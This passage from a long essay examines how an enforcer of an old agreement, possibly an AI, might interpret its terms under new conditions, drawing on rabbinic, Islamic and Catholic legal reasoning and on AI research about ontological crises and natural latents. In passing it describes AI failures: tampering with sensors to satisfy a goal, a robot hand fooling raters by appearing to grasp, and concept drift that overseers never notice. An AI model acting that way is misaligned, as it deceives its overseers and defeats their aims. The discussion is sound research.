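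If the judges are emulations of the signatories, they have a stake in whether the ten thousand copies of the woman in B's share count as human, because the copies are beings like themselves. The living signatories had no such stake. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant expected that people who discovered they were in a hypothetical situation would change their views about the moral importance of people in such situations. The emulations might sincerely say that copies deserve votes, even if the original signatories would have said the opposite. The parties could reduce this bias by asking the signatories in person before copying them, but only if somebody thought of the question in time. Informed signatories might also have rejected both one vote and ten thousand and one votes, and chosen a rule that shares votes among copies. An enforcer that adopted such a rule would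 be following Aristotle's advice, but it would also be adding a new clause to the agreement.

The method works best for the border dispute if neither party knew at signing which of them would later send programs into the other's territory. Each would then have wanted a rule it could accept whichever side it ended up on, such as one that lets programs do ordinary business but not control the power supply. The copies of A and B now know which side they are on, so the enforcer should brief them without revealing who sent the program.

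## Extending old texts through religious legal authority

A and B could leave hard cases to an office instead of trying to reconstruct what they would have decided. Its holders would train their successors, build on earlier rulings and make the final decision on what the agreement covers. On this view, an old text lasts because a recognised body of interpreters keeps applying it. Treaty parties do something similar when their later practice settles a meaning, but rabbis, Muslim jurists and Catholic theologians have done it for far longer. They have applied ancient texts for many centuries, often to things their authors had no words for.

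### Electricity on the Sabbath

The Torah forbids Jews to work on the Sabbath, and a verse in Exodus specifically forbids lighting a fire. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic teachings from around 200 CE, lists 39 categories of forbidden work, including kindling, cooking and building. Rabbis also added their own bans, which are less strict than the biblical ones, so an authority can more easily relax them when someone is in need. Broyde and Jachter (1991), two American rabbis who surveyed the debate about using electricity on the Sabbath, explain that the Talmud contains no direct precedent for electricity. Modern authorities therefore had to find an old category that fitted.

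Rabbis could extend old texts to the incandescent bulb more easily than to other devices. In the twelfth century Maimonides ruled that someone who heats a metal bar to temper it has lit a flame. A bulb's filament is also metal that glows with heat, so most authorities concluded that switching on a bulb is kindling. A minority classed it as cooking or as completing a product. Others objected that Maimonides's ruling covered only people who want to change the metal, which nobody switching on a lamp wants to do, but most authorities rejected this. Neon and fluorescent lamps produce light from gas rather than glowing metal, so Broyde and Jachter conclude that they don't count as lights in Jewish law. Yeshivat Har Etzion (2022), a religious academy in Israel, notes that rabbis also debated whether a bulb could replace the candle in rituals that need a flame. A rabbi who had forbidden switching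 on a bulb because he considered it fire had some reason to accept it in these rituals too.

Appliances such as fans produce no obvious fire. Nearly all Orthodox authorities forbid switching them on, but they disagree about why. Broyde and Jachter list six attempts to fit the act into an existing category, along with the main replies:

| Proposed category | Argument | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Creating something new (*molid*) | The rabbis forbade giving clothes a new scent, and a current is also something new | They forbade only a few such acts, and people switch appliances on and off all day |
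| Building (*boneh*) | Current turns a useless wire into a working one | Closing a circuit is like closing a door |
| Completing a product (*makeh bepatish*) | An appliance is useless until it has power | A finishing act has to be permanent or take great effort |
| Kindling, by making sparks | Switches produce sparks | Nobody intends the sparks, and they are too small to feel |
| Burning extra fuel | The power station has to burn more | The effect is indirect, and someone else may have just switched something off |
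| Cooking or burning, by heating a wire | Current makes the wire hot | Nobody intends to soften the wire, and many newer appliances have no hot wires |

Their seventh ground is tradition. Observant Jews have refrained from using electrical appliances on the Sabbath for as long as such appliances have existed, with their rabbis' approval.

The argument from building came from Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish after his main work. Margulies, in *The Hazon Ish Wasn’t Writing About Using Computers*, translates the key passages. The Chazon Ish began with an old ruling about two tools made of parts. A lamp is useful mainly when assembled, so fitting it together tightly on the Sabbath counts as building. A plasterer's pole is useful both long, for high places, and short, for low places, so joining its sections breaks only a rabbinic ban. He thought an electrical device is like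 the lamp. Without current it has substance but lacks the form that makes it useful, and switching it on brings the wire "from death to life". He didn't think it mattered that the change was temporary. He argued that sharpening a slaughter knife on the Sabbath is building even if the person means to nick the blade straight afterwards.

Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach replied that a device such as a fan is not broken when it is off, because its makers designed it to go on and off. He also rejected the other proposed categories and concluded that Sabbath law forbids electricity only when people use it to do something forbidden, such as cooking. But he let people rely on this conclusion only when they had an urgent need. He feared that they would go on to switch on incandescent lights, and he thought observant Jews should respect a tradition that nearly all rabbis had approved, even though he believed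 its premises were wrong.

Most authorities agree with Auerbach that closing a circuit isn't building, but they still take the Chazon Ish's view into account, and observant Jews still avoid flipping switches on Shabbat. The debate about the reasons continues, and *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025) again rejects the building argument, comparing flipping a switch to unfolding a chair. If Auerbach was right, the community has maintained a stable practice for over a century even though the original law does not require it.

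Which of the disputed reasons a rabbi accepts still matters in emergencies. When a disease was killing a kibbutz's chickens, Rabbi Shmuel David allowed its members to telephone a vet on the Sabbath if they used the phone in an unusual way. He thought Auerbach was probably right, and that even if Auerbach was wrong, a rabbinic ban on creating something new could give way to such a need. He could not have reasoned this way if he had accepted the Chazon Ish's view that switching on a device breaks a biblical law.

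Authorities have also disagreed about turning on electric lights during festivals, when Jews may transfer an existing flame but not light a new one. Some permitted it, arguing that the flame is already in the wires. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef sided with the majority, who prohibited it, but advised against strongly rebuking people whose own rabbis allowed it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several Sephardi rabbis in Israel permitted video calls so that isolated people could join their families' Passover meal, but other rabbis objected.

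Margulies thinks that opponents of using computers, who often cite the Chazon Ish, misread him. In his view, a transistor does useful work whether it is on or off, like the plasterer's pole, so using a computer that stays on would not be building even by the Chazon Ish's standard. The Chazon Ish wrote only a few decades ago, and interpreters already disagree about what he meant. An enforcer that serves for ten thousand years would have the same trouble interpreting its own early rulings.

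### Analogy and the aims of Islamic law

Muslim jurists often extend a text by *qiyas*, a form of analogy with four parts: an original case that a text settles, a new case that no text mentions, the ruling on the original case, and the effective cause, which is the feature on which that ruling depends. If the new case shares that feature, the jurist applies the same ruling to it. For example, the Quran forbids wine, and jurists commonly identify the effective cause as intoxication, so they also forbid a new drug that intoxicates. Identifying the cause is the hard part. A jurist who thought the ban depended on the drink being made from fermented grapes would have no reason to extend it to the drug.

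The Quran also allows travellers to shorten their prayers. The obvious purpose is to spare them hardship, but jurists usually treat the journey itself as the effective cause because they can't measure hardship reliably. So a passenger on a comfortable train may shorten the prayers, but an exhausted labourer at home may not. This is somewhat unfair to the labourer, but it makes rulings more predictable because jurists don't have to decide how broadly to state the purpose.

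Jurists can also reason from the *maqasid*, the aims of the law as a whole. JAKIM's *A Guideline of Performing Ibadah at the International Space Station (ISS)* (2007) defines these as safeguarding religion, mind, life, property and offspring. JAKIM, Malaysia's Department of Islamic Development, prepared the guideline for the country's first astronaut, Sheikh Muszaphar Shukor, who flew to the station in October 2007, during the fasting month of Ramadan.

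Muslims pray five times a day, at times that depend on the Sun, and face the Kaaba in Mecca. The International Space Station circles the Earth 16 times in 24 hours. Fischer (2008) points out in *Islamic Religious Practice in Outer Space* that an astronaut who treated each orbit as a day would have to pray 80 times in 24 hours. According to the Saudi Gazette's *How do you pray in outer space?*, the direction of Mecca can also swing by nearly 180 degrees during one prayer. Orbit separated two meanings of "day", 24 hours and one cycle of light and darkness. Over most of the Earth the two go together, so nobody had needed to say which one defined a day of prayer.

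JAKIM decided that a day lasts 24 hours and that prayer times should follow the time zone of the launch site, Baikonur in Kazakhstan. When praying, the astronaut should face the Kaaba if possible, otherwise its projection, otherwise the Earth, and otherwise anywhere. The guideline also ranks postures. An astronaut who can't stand upright may stand in some other way, or failing that sit, then lie down, then use his eyelids to mark the changes of posture, and as a last resort imagine the whole sequence. Muslims without water may normally cleanse themselves with clean sand or dust, and JAKIM let the astronaut strike a clean wall or mirror instead, even if there was no dust on it. *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 33*, from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, gives the same ranking for direction and much the same one for posture.

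Fischer observes that these solutions follow the classical rules for travellers. In terms of *qiyas*, the traveller on Earth is the original case, the astronaut is the new case, the journey is the effective cause, and the ruling is permission to shorten and combine prayers. But the analogy doesn't explain everything JAKIM decided. It gives no clear reason to prefer Baikonur's clock to Mecca's, so JAKIM had to choose. The ranked lists look more like reasoning from the law's aims, because they preserve as much of the prayer as conditions allow. An astronaut can also follow them when no jurist is available, which would be useful to a distant outpost that has to wait a century for an answer.

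Shukor reported that he had no difficulty praying. Scholars from Egypt and Guinea have since issued their own rulings on prayer in space. Disagreement on this question does little harm, because astronauts can follow different scholars without depriving each other of anything.

### Meat without slaughter

Islamic law requires Muslims to slaughter most animals in a prescribed way before eating them. Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells, which can come from a living animal. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy considered cultivated meat at a meeting in Doha in May 2025. Many Islamic countries often treat the academy's rulings as the most authoritative, according to *A review of the discussions on cultivated meat from the Islamic perspective*.

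The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Shari’ah Ruling on the Consumption and Marketing of Cultivated Meat* (2025) permits cultivated meat on several conditions. The cells must come from an animal of a kind Muslims may eat, either living or properly slaughtered. Producers may not grow the cells in flowing blood or add anything forbidden, such as pig gelatin, and a credible specialised authority must supervise the process. The academy added that cultivated meat should not replace ordinary meat.

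Later in 2025, JAKIM also permitted cultivated meat but required the cells to come from animals slaughtered under Islamic law, FoodBev reports. A steak grown from the cells of a living cow could be permissible under the academy's ruling but not in Malaysia. Muis' *Fatwa on cultivated meat* (2024) had already announced a ruling by Singapore's Fatwa Committee that cultivated meat is generally permissible. The committee relied on the principles of preserving human life and protecting the environment, according to Mothership (2024). Protecting the environment isn't one of the five aims in JAKIM's definition. A jurist who appeals to it must either add it to the list or derive it from another aim, such as protecting life, so reasoning from aims leaves the interpreter a good deal of freedom.

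Jewish authorities have disagreed even more sharply about a cultivated steak from the Israeli company Aleph Farms. Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi at the time, David Lau, ruled that it could count as *pareve*, meaning neither meat nor dairy. Gross's *Kosher cheeseburgers?* reports that the ruling depended on the company marketing the steak as an alternative to meat. The head of the Orthodox Union, an American body that certifies kosher food, considered the steak to be meat and inherently unkosher, according to The Forward. The Orthodox Union avoided part of the problem by approving chicken grown from stem cells taken from eggs, a source it thought everyone could accept. Its own rabbis still disagreed about how to classify the product, JTA reports.

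Halal certifiers still have no single standard, although Saudi Arabia is trying to establish one (FoodNavigator, *One halal standard to rule them all?*, 2026). Companies can sell food without a single standard. Gavilán and Muniesa report in *La primera carne cultivada con certificación halal del mundo* that restaurants have begun serving the first cultivated meat with halal certification, a mixture of chicken cells and plant ingredients from the American company Upside Foods. The certifier, Circle H International, took about a year to assess it.

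### Newman's tests and the ban on usury

John Henry Newman, an English theologian, proposed a way to tell whether an authority has developed a teaching or corrupted it. He was defending the Catholic Church against the charge that it had abandoned early Christianity. Newman's *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* lists seven signs of a true development:

- It keeps its type, as a young bird grows into an adult bird and not a fish.
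- It keeps the principles it started with.
- It can absorb outside ideas without losing its unity.
- It follows logically from the original teaching.
- Early hints anticipate its later form.
- It protects what came before and does not reverse it.
- It stays vigorous for a long time.

The Church's treatment of usury is a good test case. *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine* (Noonan, 1999) traces the ban from a church council of 1139. By the later twelfth century, usury meant anything a lender received beyond the sum lent. Theologians held that even intending to profit from a loan was a mortal sin, and a usurer who wanted forgiveness had to give the profit back. But the ban did not cover partnerships in which one person supplied money and another labour.

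In the sixteenth century, theologians at Tübingen defended combining a partnership with insurance. Suppose an investor puts 100 florins into a business and expects a profit of 12. He gives up 3 florins of that profit to have his capital guaranteed, and another 4 to receive a fixed return. He is now guaranteed 5 florins, as if he had lent the money at 5 per cent, although nobody has signed a loan. Other theologians allowed lenders to charge for the profit they could have made elsewhere. Several popes condemned the new arrangements, but the theologians' views prevailed. When Benedict XIV repeated the old ban on charging interest for a loan in 1745, there were so many exceptions that little was left to enforce. He accepted that there could be legitimate grounds for interest apart from the loan itself, according to The Distributist Review's *Is Usury Still a Sin?*. In the nineteenth century,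 Rome told confessors not to trouble people who admitted to making money by lending.

This history does well on several of Newman's tests. The theologians built on contracts that the Church already allowed, and the old exemption for partnerships anticipated later arguments about risk. They also absorbed what merchants, bankers and missionaries told them about trade.

Whether they reversed the earlier teaching depends on how one states it. If the teaching was that a lender may take nothing beyond the sum lent, they reversed it. But in a passage quoted by Catholic Answers, Noonan says the only dogma was a ban on profiting from a loan without a just title, and that this remains unchanged. On that description, later theologians only recognised more just titles. A teaching, like the purpose of a treaty, looks more continuous when stated more generally. Noonan also calls the twelfth-century prohibition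 dead, and a critical review in First Things, *Development or Reversal?*, says he came to see many changes in moral doctrine as an about-face.

The test of logical sequence is weaker than it sounds. Newman argued that Lutheranism had turned into unbelief by such orderly steps that the change was a faithful development of Luther's original idea. By that standard, an enforcer could pass the test while reasoning its way to a result that the signatories would have hated. Newman did not rely on this test alone, and he accepted that his seven tests varied in strength. But an authority that applies them to its own record has an obvious reason to find that its changes were faithful developments.

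Slavery is a harder case for claims that Church teaching has been continuous. The Church's Holy Office ruled in 1866 that buying and selling slaves did not violate natural law, while Pope John Paul II later taught that slavery is always wrong. Few people would want to reverse that improvement, but an enforcer that revised a treaty in the same way would be imposing terms the parties had not accepted.

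### What a secular enforcer would lack

Catholics have a religious reason to trust their interpreters through such changes. Noonan writes that the Church judges whose experience counts, and that believers can be sure of the Holy Spirit's guidance. A and B have no comparable reason to trust a court or an AI system. They can rely on their consent at signing and on the enforcer's record, but a party that keeps losing will probably come to doubt both.

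Even religious authority does not always hold a community together. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, the Catholic bishops voted 2,308 to 70 to recognise a right to religious freedom, after the Church had supported punishing heretics for centuries. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre objected that if the new teaching was true, the old teaching was false. In 1988 he consecrated bishops without the pope's permission, and Rome declared him excommunicated. Jewish movements have also divided over Sabbath law. Conservative rabbis generally reject the Orthodox argument that turning on an incandescent light counts as kindling a fire. Each side can trace its teachers back centuries, but this doesn't show which side is more faithful to the original text.

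People who disagree about Sabbath law can follow different rabbis, and Muslims can follow different rulings on cultivated meat. A and B share a border, so they can't each follow their own enforcer's view of what counts as entering. If the office split, each party would recognise the half that favoured it, and the agreement might collapse.

Religious authorities can also resolve doubts by telling people to abstain. Someone who leaves a fan off all Saturday bears the discomfort personally and may value the discipline. If the enforcer tells B to shut down its machine workers because they might suffer, B loses their work and A gets what it wanted. Caution can therefore favor one rival over the other. Auerbach accepted a ban he thought mistaken because he belonged to the community that kept it, but B has no such tie to A.

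An appointed office would be most useful where several answers would work and the parties mainly need to agree on one, as with JAKIM's choice of Baikonur time. Part of the border dispute is like this, because A and B could both plan around any clear rule about programs sent by radio. An office could also fix how many votes the woman and her ten thousand copies have, and people might come to accept the number while still disagreeing about the reason. But a ruling can't change whether the machines feel anything. If the office let B keep them running and they did suffer, the ban would have failed no matter how long people obeyed the office.

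## Translating goals from an old model of the world to a new one

The sixth method replaces much of an interpreter's judgment with a calculation. The enforcer compares the signatories' model of the world with the current one, works out which old states correspond to which new ones, and uses those correspondences to translate the agreement's terms. Researchers developed the idea for artificial agents, which can face this problem more abruptly than a court. A rabbi or judge facing an unfamiliar case can look for an analogy, but a program with a goal about atoms may be unable to evaluate that goal once its model of the world no longer includes atoms.

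Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now requires.

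Designers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent that cares only about its readings may tamper with whatever produces them. Similarly, if a ban on suffering were stated as a limit on a dial reading, an enforcer could satisfy it by breaking the dial.

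### How de Blanc's method works

An agent's *utility function*, U, gives each state in its old model a number for how good that state is. To value states in a new model, the agent needs a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. The utility of a new state is the utility of the old state that φ maps it to, so the new utility function is U∘φ. If a new state has no exact counterpart, φ can spread it over several old states with weights that add up to 1, and its utility is the weighted average of theirs.

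The hard part is choosing the map. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels given to their states. The map should match the models exactly if they differ only in their labels, and nearly exactly if they are nearly the same. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same possible actions and sensor readings.

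A good map lets the agent use either model to predict what the other would predict. To test a map, the agent uses φ to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back with a second map. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The agent runs the same test in the other direction, and also checks that the translated states lead it to expect the right sensor readings.

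De Blanc measures the errors with *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which shows how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For each outcome, the agent divides the true probability by the approximate one, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by the true probability, then adds up the results. If a coin is fair but the approximation gives heads a 90 per cent chance, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. It would be zero if the approximation were perfect. The agent adds up the divergences for all the actions and readings, in both directions, and looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

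De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program made small improvements to the maps until it could find no more, and over ten runs it got stuck on several different answers. The best run matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The agent's translated goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

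De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy test, because the two old squares that shared the new middle square both had a utility of 0. It doesn't show what should happen when a new state falls between a good old state and a bad one.

### A state that is half good

Suppose the signatories' model had only two states that mattered to the border clause. Either A has stayed out of B's territory, with a utility of 1, or A has entered it, with a utility of 0. The enforcer's new model has three states, in which A has no presence there, runs a program there by radio, or has sent ships. The map matches these to "stayed out" with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the remaining weight goes to "entered". The state with the program is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, so the three new utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.

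The 0.5 has no obvious justification. It reflects only how well each old state predicts what happens when the program runs, not the probability that A has entered, since everyone may know exactly what A did. Averaging the utilities also commits the enforcer to trade-offs that nobody negotiated. For example, the enforcer would rather let the program run than accept a gamble with a 40 per cent chance that A stays out and a 60 per cent chance that A sends ships, because that gamble is worth only 0.4. But B might fear the program more than the ships, or might not mind it at all.

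The weight also depends on what the models describe. On a radar screen, A appears to have stayed out, but to the operators of B's power supply, A may seem present. De Blanc's procedure doesn't account for which predictions matter to the clause. If the designers included many radar readings and few facts about power stations, the map would probably favour "stayed out". A party that helped choose the sensors could therefore influence the ruling.

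A defender of the method can answer that any other number would also need a justification, and that 0.5 at least lies between the values of the two states that the new one resembles. Averaging would make more sense if the enforcer treated the weight as its uncertainty about how the signatories would have classed the program. But the weight would then have to come from evidence about the signatories, which comparing two models of the world doesn't provide. The method is safest when all the old states in the mixture have the same utility, just as Field's rule settles a case when both kinds of mass give the same answer.

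### Whether the right map exists

Readers had doubts as soon as the method appeared. In a forum thread from May 2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical problems remained unsolved. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on which distribution is treated as the true one. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the approximation treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits, but if the two distributions swap roles, it is 0.74 bits. De Blanc says which distribution he treats as true, but he doesn't explain why this measure is right for translating values.

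Two maps can do equally well and give opposite goals. Suppose an agent wants to be in the first of two rooms that look exactly alike in its model, and its only action is to move to the other room. A map that swaps the rooms predicts everything as well as one that keeps them in place, so de Blanc's criterion doesn't determine which room the agent is supposed to want. The designers would have to keep some record outside the model, such as a mark on a door.

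There may also be no good map at all. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that some simple patterns of behaviour have several models that predict them perfectly, although no map between the models preserves their structure even approximately. De Blanc had expected two models of the same reality to resemble each other. Cifuentes's result covers only maps that send each state to a single state, so it doesn't rule out every map of de Blanc's kind, which can spread a state over several.

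Cifuentes reports a more encouraging result for two restricted kinds of model. *Linear* models represent states as points in a space where ordinary linear algebra applies. In *predictive* models, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. For both kinds, under certain conditions, the smallest models of slightly different behaviours all map approximately onto a common one. Designers could therefore make later translation easier by keeping an enforcer's models in one of these forms, though they cannot control the form of the ideas that human signatories had in mind.

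Another objection is that an agent may never abandon its first ontology. If its designers write its initial beliefs and goals in the same ontology, it will interpret everything it learns in those terms. It may become more and more confused, or it may find a way to describe new phenomena using the old concepts. For example, an agent that believes only in classical particles could explain quantum experiments by supposing that it lives inside a vast computer made of such particles. Its utility function would still apply without translation, but perhaps not to what its designers meant. If the agent had a goal about temperature, it might try to control the temperature of the imaginary computer.

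If this objection is right, the crisis still occurs but is harder to notice. LessWrong's wiki page *Ontological Crisis* points out that an AI system that could no longer understand the world at all would pose no threat, whereas changes in its ontology could go undetected until something went wrong. The same is true of an enforcer. If it stopped and reported that "suffering" no longer matched anything in its model, A and B could at least discuss what to do. But if its model contained only people, animals and machinery, it might classify B's workers as machinery and never report a problem.

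### Humans in the same position

The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that people face the same problem. He imagines a robot built to collect spare change around a house, with a model of the world that contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of household objects as input and the new model supplies particles instead.

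Dai thinks that people also use a model whose basic categories are oneself, other people and "dumb matter". In this model, pain is something like a label attached to a person. Physics has no such labels, and nobody knows how to restate human values in terms of particles. People continue to function because they keep their old model and values, and use modern physics only when they need it to make a particular prediction. An engineer can rely on quantum mechanics at work without deciding which movements of particles make up her daughter's pain.

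Dai considers this a clever solution but doubts that it will keep working when people can run many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. The woman with ten thousand copies is an example. The signatories' model may have contained only a state in which she votes and a state in which she doesn't. A world in which only the original woman votes and a world in which every copy votes could both correspond to the state in which she votes. The translated goal would then give both worlds the same value, so the enforcer would have no reason to prefer either.

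Dai also suggests that the problem may have no solution. Many people want a moral rule to be more than an arbitrary choice, but evolution put human models of the world together piece by piece, and there may be no principled way to translate them. One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions. Even if everyone requires the robot to go on collecting change in its original surroundings, many goals meet that requirement but differ in everything else.

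Another reader thought that the translation already exists. The world causes people's everyday picture of it, and people judge that picture, so their values are already about the real world through their perceptions. On this view, the enforcer can use whatever process led the signatories to see something as a person in pain, instead of searching for φ.

But that process can make mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, and people approved because it looked like a grasp. An enforcer that copied their perceptions would count this as grasping.

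Lang and Forré propose modelling what the observer believed had happened and treating their approval as approval of that. If the observer thought the hand was holding the ball, they value holding it, and an AI system should learn to hold it. In their theory, people judge an event by adding up how strongly various features are present, each weighted by how much they like it. An AI system that describes the world with other features can still learn these values if a linear translation from its features to the human ones fits people's beliefs about what they observed, and if those beliefs cover enough combinations of features. The signatories' beliefs may not, because they had never observed a being that showed every sign of distress and felt nothing, or at least had no way of knowing if they had.

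### Beliefs when new possibilities appear

An enforcer also has to revise its beliefs when it learns of a possibility that nobody had thought of. Ordinary probability theory covers how to update when evidence rules out possibilities on a list, but not when the list gets longer. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reducing the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so that the ratios between them stay the same.

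Suppose the enforcer assigns probability 0.6 to B's machines feeling nothing and 0.4 to their feeling distress. Scientists then describe a third kind of state that fits neither description, and the enforcer assigns it probability 0.1. It multiplies each old probability by 0.9, which gives 0.54 and 0.36, so their ratio is still three to two. B therefore can't argue that the discovery alone made distress less likely relative to no feeling. If scientists later rule out the third possibility, ordinary Bayesian updating restores 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule is called *reverse Bayesianism*.

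The rule doesn't determine the 0.1. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that "our theory does not predict the probability of the new events" (quoted in Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*). Chakravarty and colleagues show that the enforcer can fill in more of the missing numbers if the results of different actions are independent. For example, whether drilling for gas pollutes groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether imported gas catches fire. But even then, the enforcer needs to know how likely each newly discovered result is.

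The original rule also assumes that every old possibility remains possible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalises the 2013 theory by dropping this assumption, because scientific discoveries often violate it. The paper's example is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the substance that physicists thought filled empty space. The result counted strongly against the existing theory and led physicists to look for new ones. The revised rule keeps the probability ratios only between the old possibilities that remain possible. If three possibilities have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a discovery eliminates the first while adding a new one with a probability of 0.1, the other two old possibilities now have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36.

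Decisions can change even when beliefs stay stable. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in a comment on the theory, prove that when someone learns of a new consequence, the theory allows any reversal of their preferences between actions. This is reasonable, because an action that looked best may turn out to have a terrible result nobody had considered. The rule could stop an enforcer from manipulating the old odds, but it doesn't determine whether the third kind of state counts as suffering or how bad it is.

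### Quine and the problem of translation

De Blanc's method relies on the idea that two models correspond if they make the same predictions. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to doubt this in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever the linguist points at one of these, she also points at the others. She can ask more questions, but she also has to translate the words for "same" and "part", and she can adjust those translations to fit any of her guesses. Quine's thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do, and that there is no further fact about which manual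 is right.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin *Natural Latents* with a related argument of Quine's, that theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while having completely different internal structures. They observe that communication still works. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already narrowed down the possible meanings. This doesn't refute Quine, since babies might simply share adults' biases. But it raises the question of which concepts are sure to survive translation, which Wentworth and Lorell answer with a theorem.

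### The natural latents theorem

A *latent variable* is a hidden quantity that someone includes in a model to explain what they observe. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations. Alice wants to be certain that she can express her latent variable in terms of Bob's, without knowing in advance what Bob's will be. The theorem has two background assumptions:

- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might see in the two observations. They may disagree about the rest of the world.
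- **Mediation:** each person's latent variable fully explains the connection between the observations. Once Alice knows its value, learning one observation tells her nothing more about the other. For example, two sets of rolls of a loaded die are connected only through the way the die is loaded.

Alice's variable must also meet a third condition, *redundancy*. She must be able to work out its value from either observation alone, as someone can tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of its painted frame. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*.

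These conditions guarantee translation because Alice can work out the value of her variable from either observation alone, so it contains only information that the two observations share. Bob's variable explains everything that connects the observations, so it must contain all the information they share. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can therefore work out the value of Alice's. Bob's variable may also contain much other information. If it is a natural latent too, each variable determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

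No weaker condition would give Alice the same guarantee. Bob could use the whole first observation as his latent variable. This crude choice satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows the first observation can't learn any more about it from the second. Alice can then translate only if the first observation determines her variable. Bob could equally have used the second observation, so the second must also determine her variable. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. A variable that fails it may still translate into a particular Bob's model, but Alice can't count on this before she meets him.

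Wentworth and Lorell's main example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two small regions that are far apart each contain so many molecules that either one gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region are almost no help in predicting those in the other, so mediation holds approximately too. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. If de Blanc's agent has a quantum model that makes nearly the same predictions about the two regions and explains the connection between them, the agent can recover temperature from it, even if the model has no atoms.

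The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results usually agree, but may differ if the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first result. If the terms of an agreement were close to natural latents, an enforcer could in principle put a similar limit on what a translation might lose.

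### Concepts outside the theorem

Many useful concepts are not natural latents, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. Suppose someone observes the surnames and heights of two brothers. Their parents' genes and home help explain why the heights are similar, but can't be worked out from one brother alone. The surname can be read from either brother's record, but it doesn't explain the heights. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the two observations share some value that can be read from each of them, and have no other connection once that value is known. Even temperature can fail this test. If someone has just lit a fire at one end of a room, different regions have different temperatures, so no single "temperature of the room" can be read from each of them.

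The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. It therefore applies where an old theory got some part of the world right, as Newton's did for slow objects, but not to witchcraft, because people who believed in witchcraft expected things that do not happen. The theorem also does not identify which old word goes with which variable. Wentworth and Lorell say that people still have to do the hard work of finding this out.

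A concept can also stop mattering even when it translates perfectly. Suppose A and B agree to keep every habitat below 30 degrees so that its inhabitants stay comfortable. Centuries later, the inhabitants are machines that run best at 80 degrees. The enforcer can translate "temperature" into any later physics without loss, but the clause will protect nobody. The old rule about impotent husbands went wrong in the same way once blood tests appeared. No theorem about prediction can show what people would care about after such changes, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is partly an attempt to find out.

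### Whether separately trained networks form the same concepts

If different minds naturally arrive at the same concepts, translation may be easier in practice than these limits suggest. Researchers can test this on neural networks, which turn each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that the representations of networks trained on images and those trained on text became more similar as the networks improved.

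Part of that trend came from how researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that longer lists of numbers tend to look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with many layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and measured how much similarity remained.

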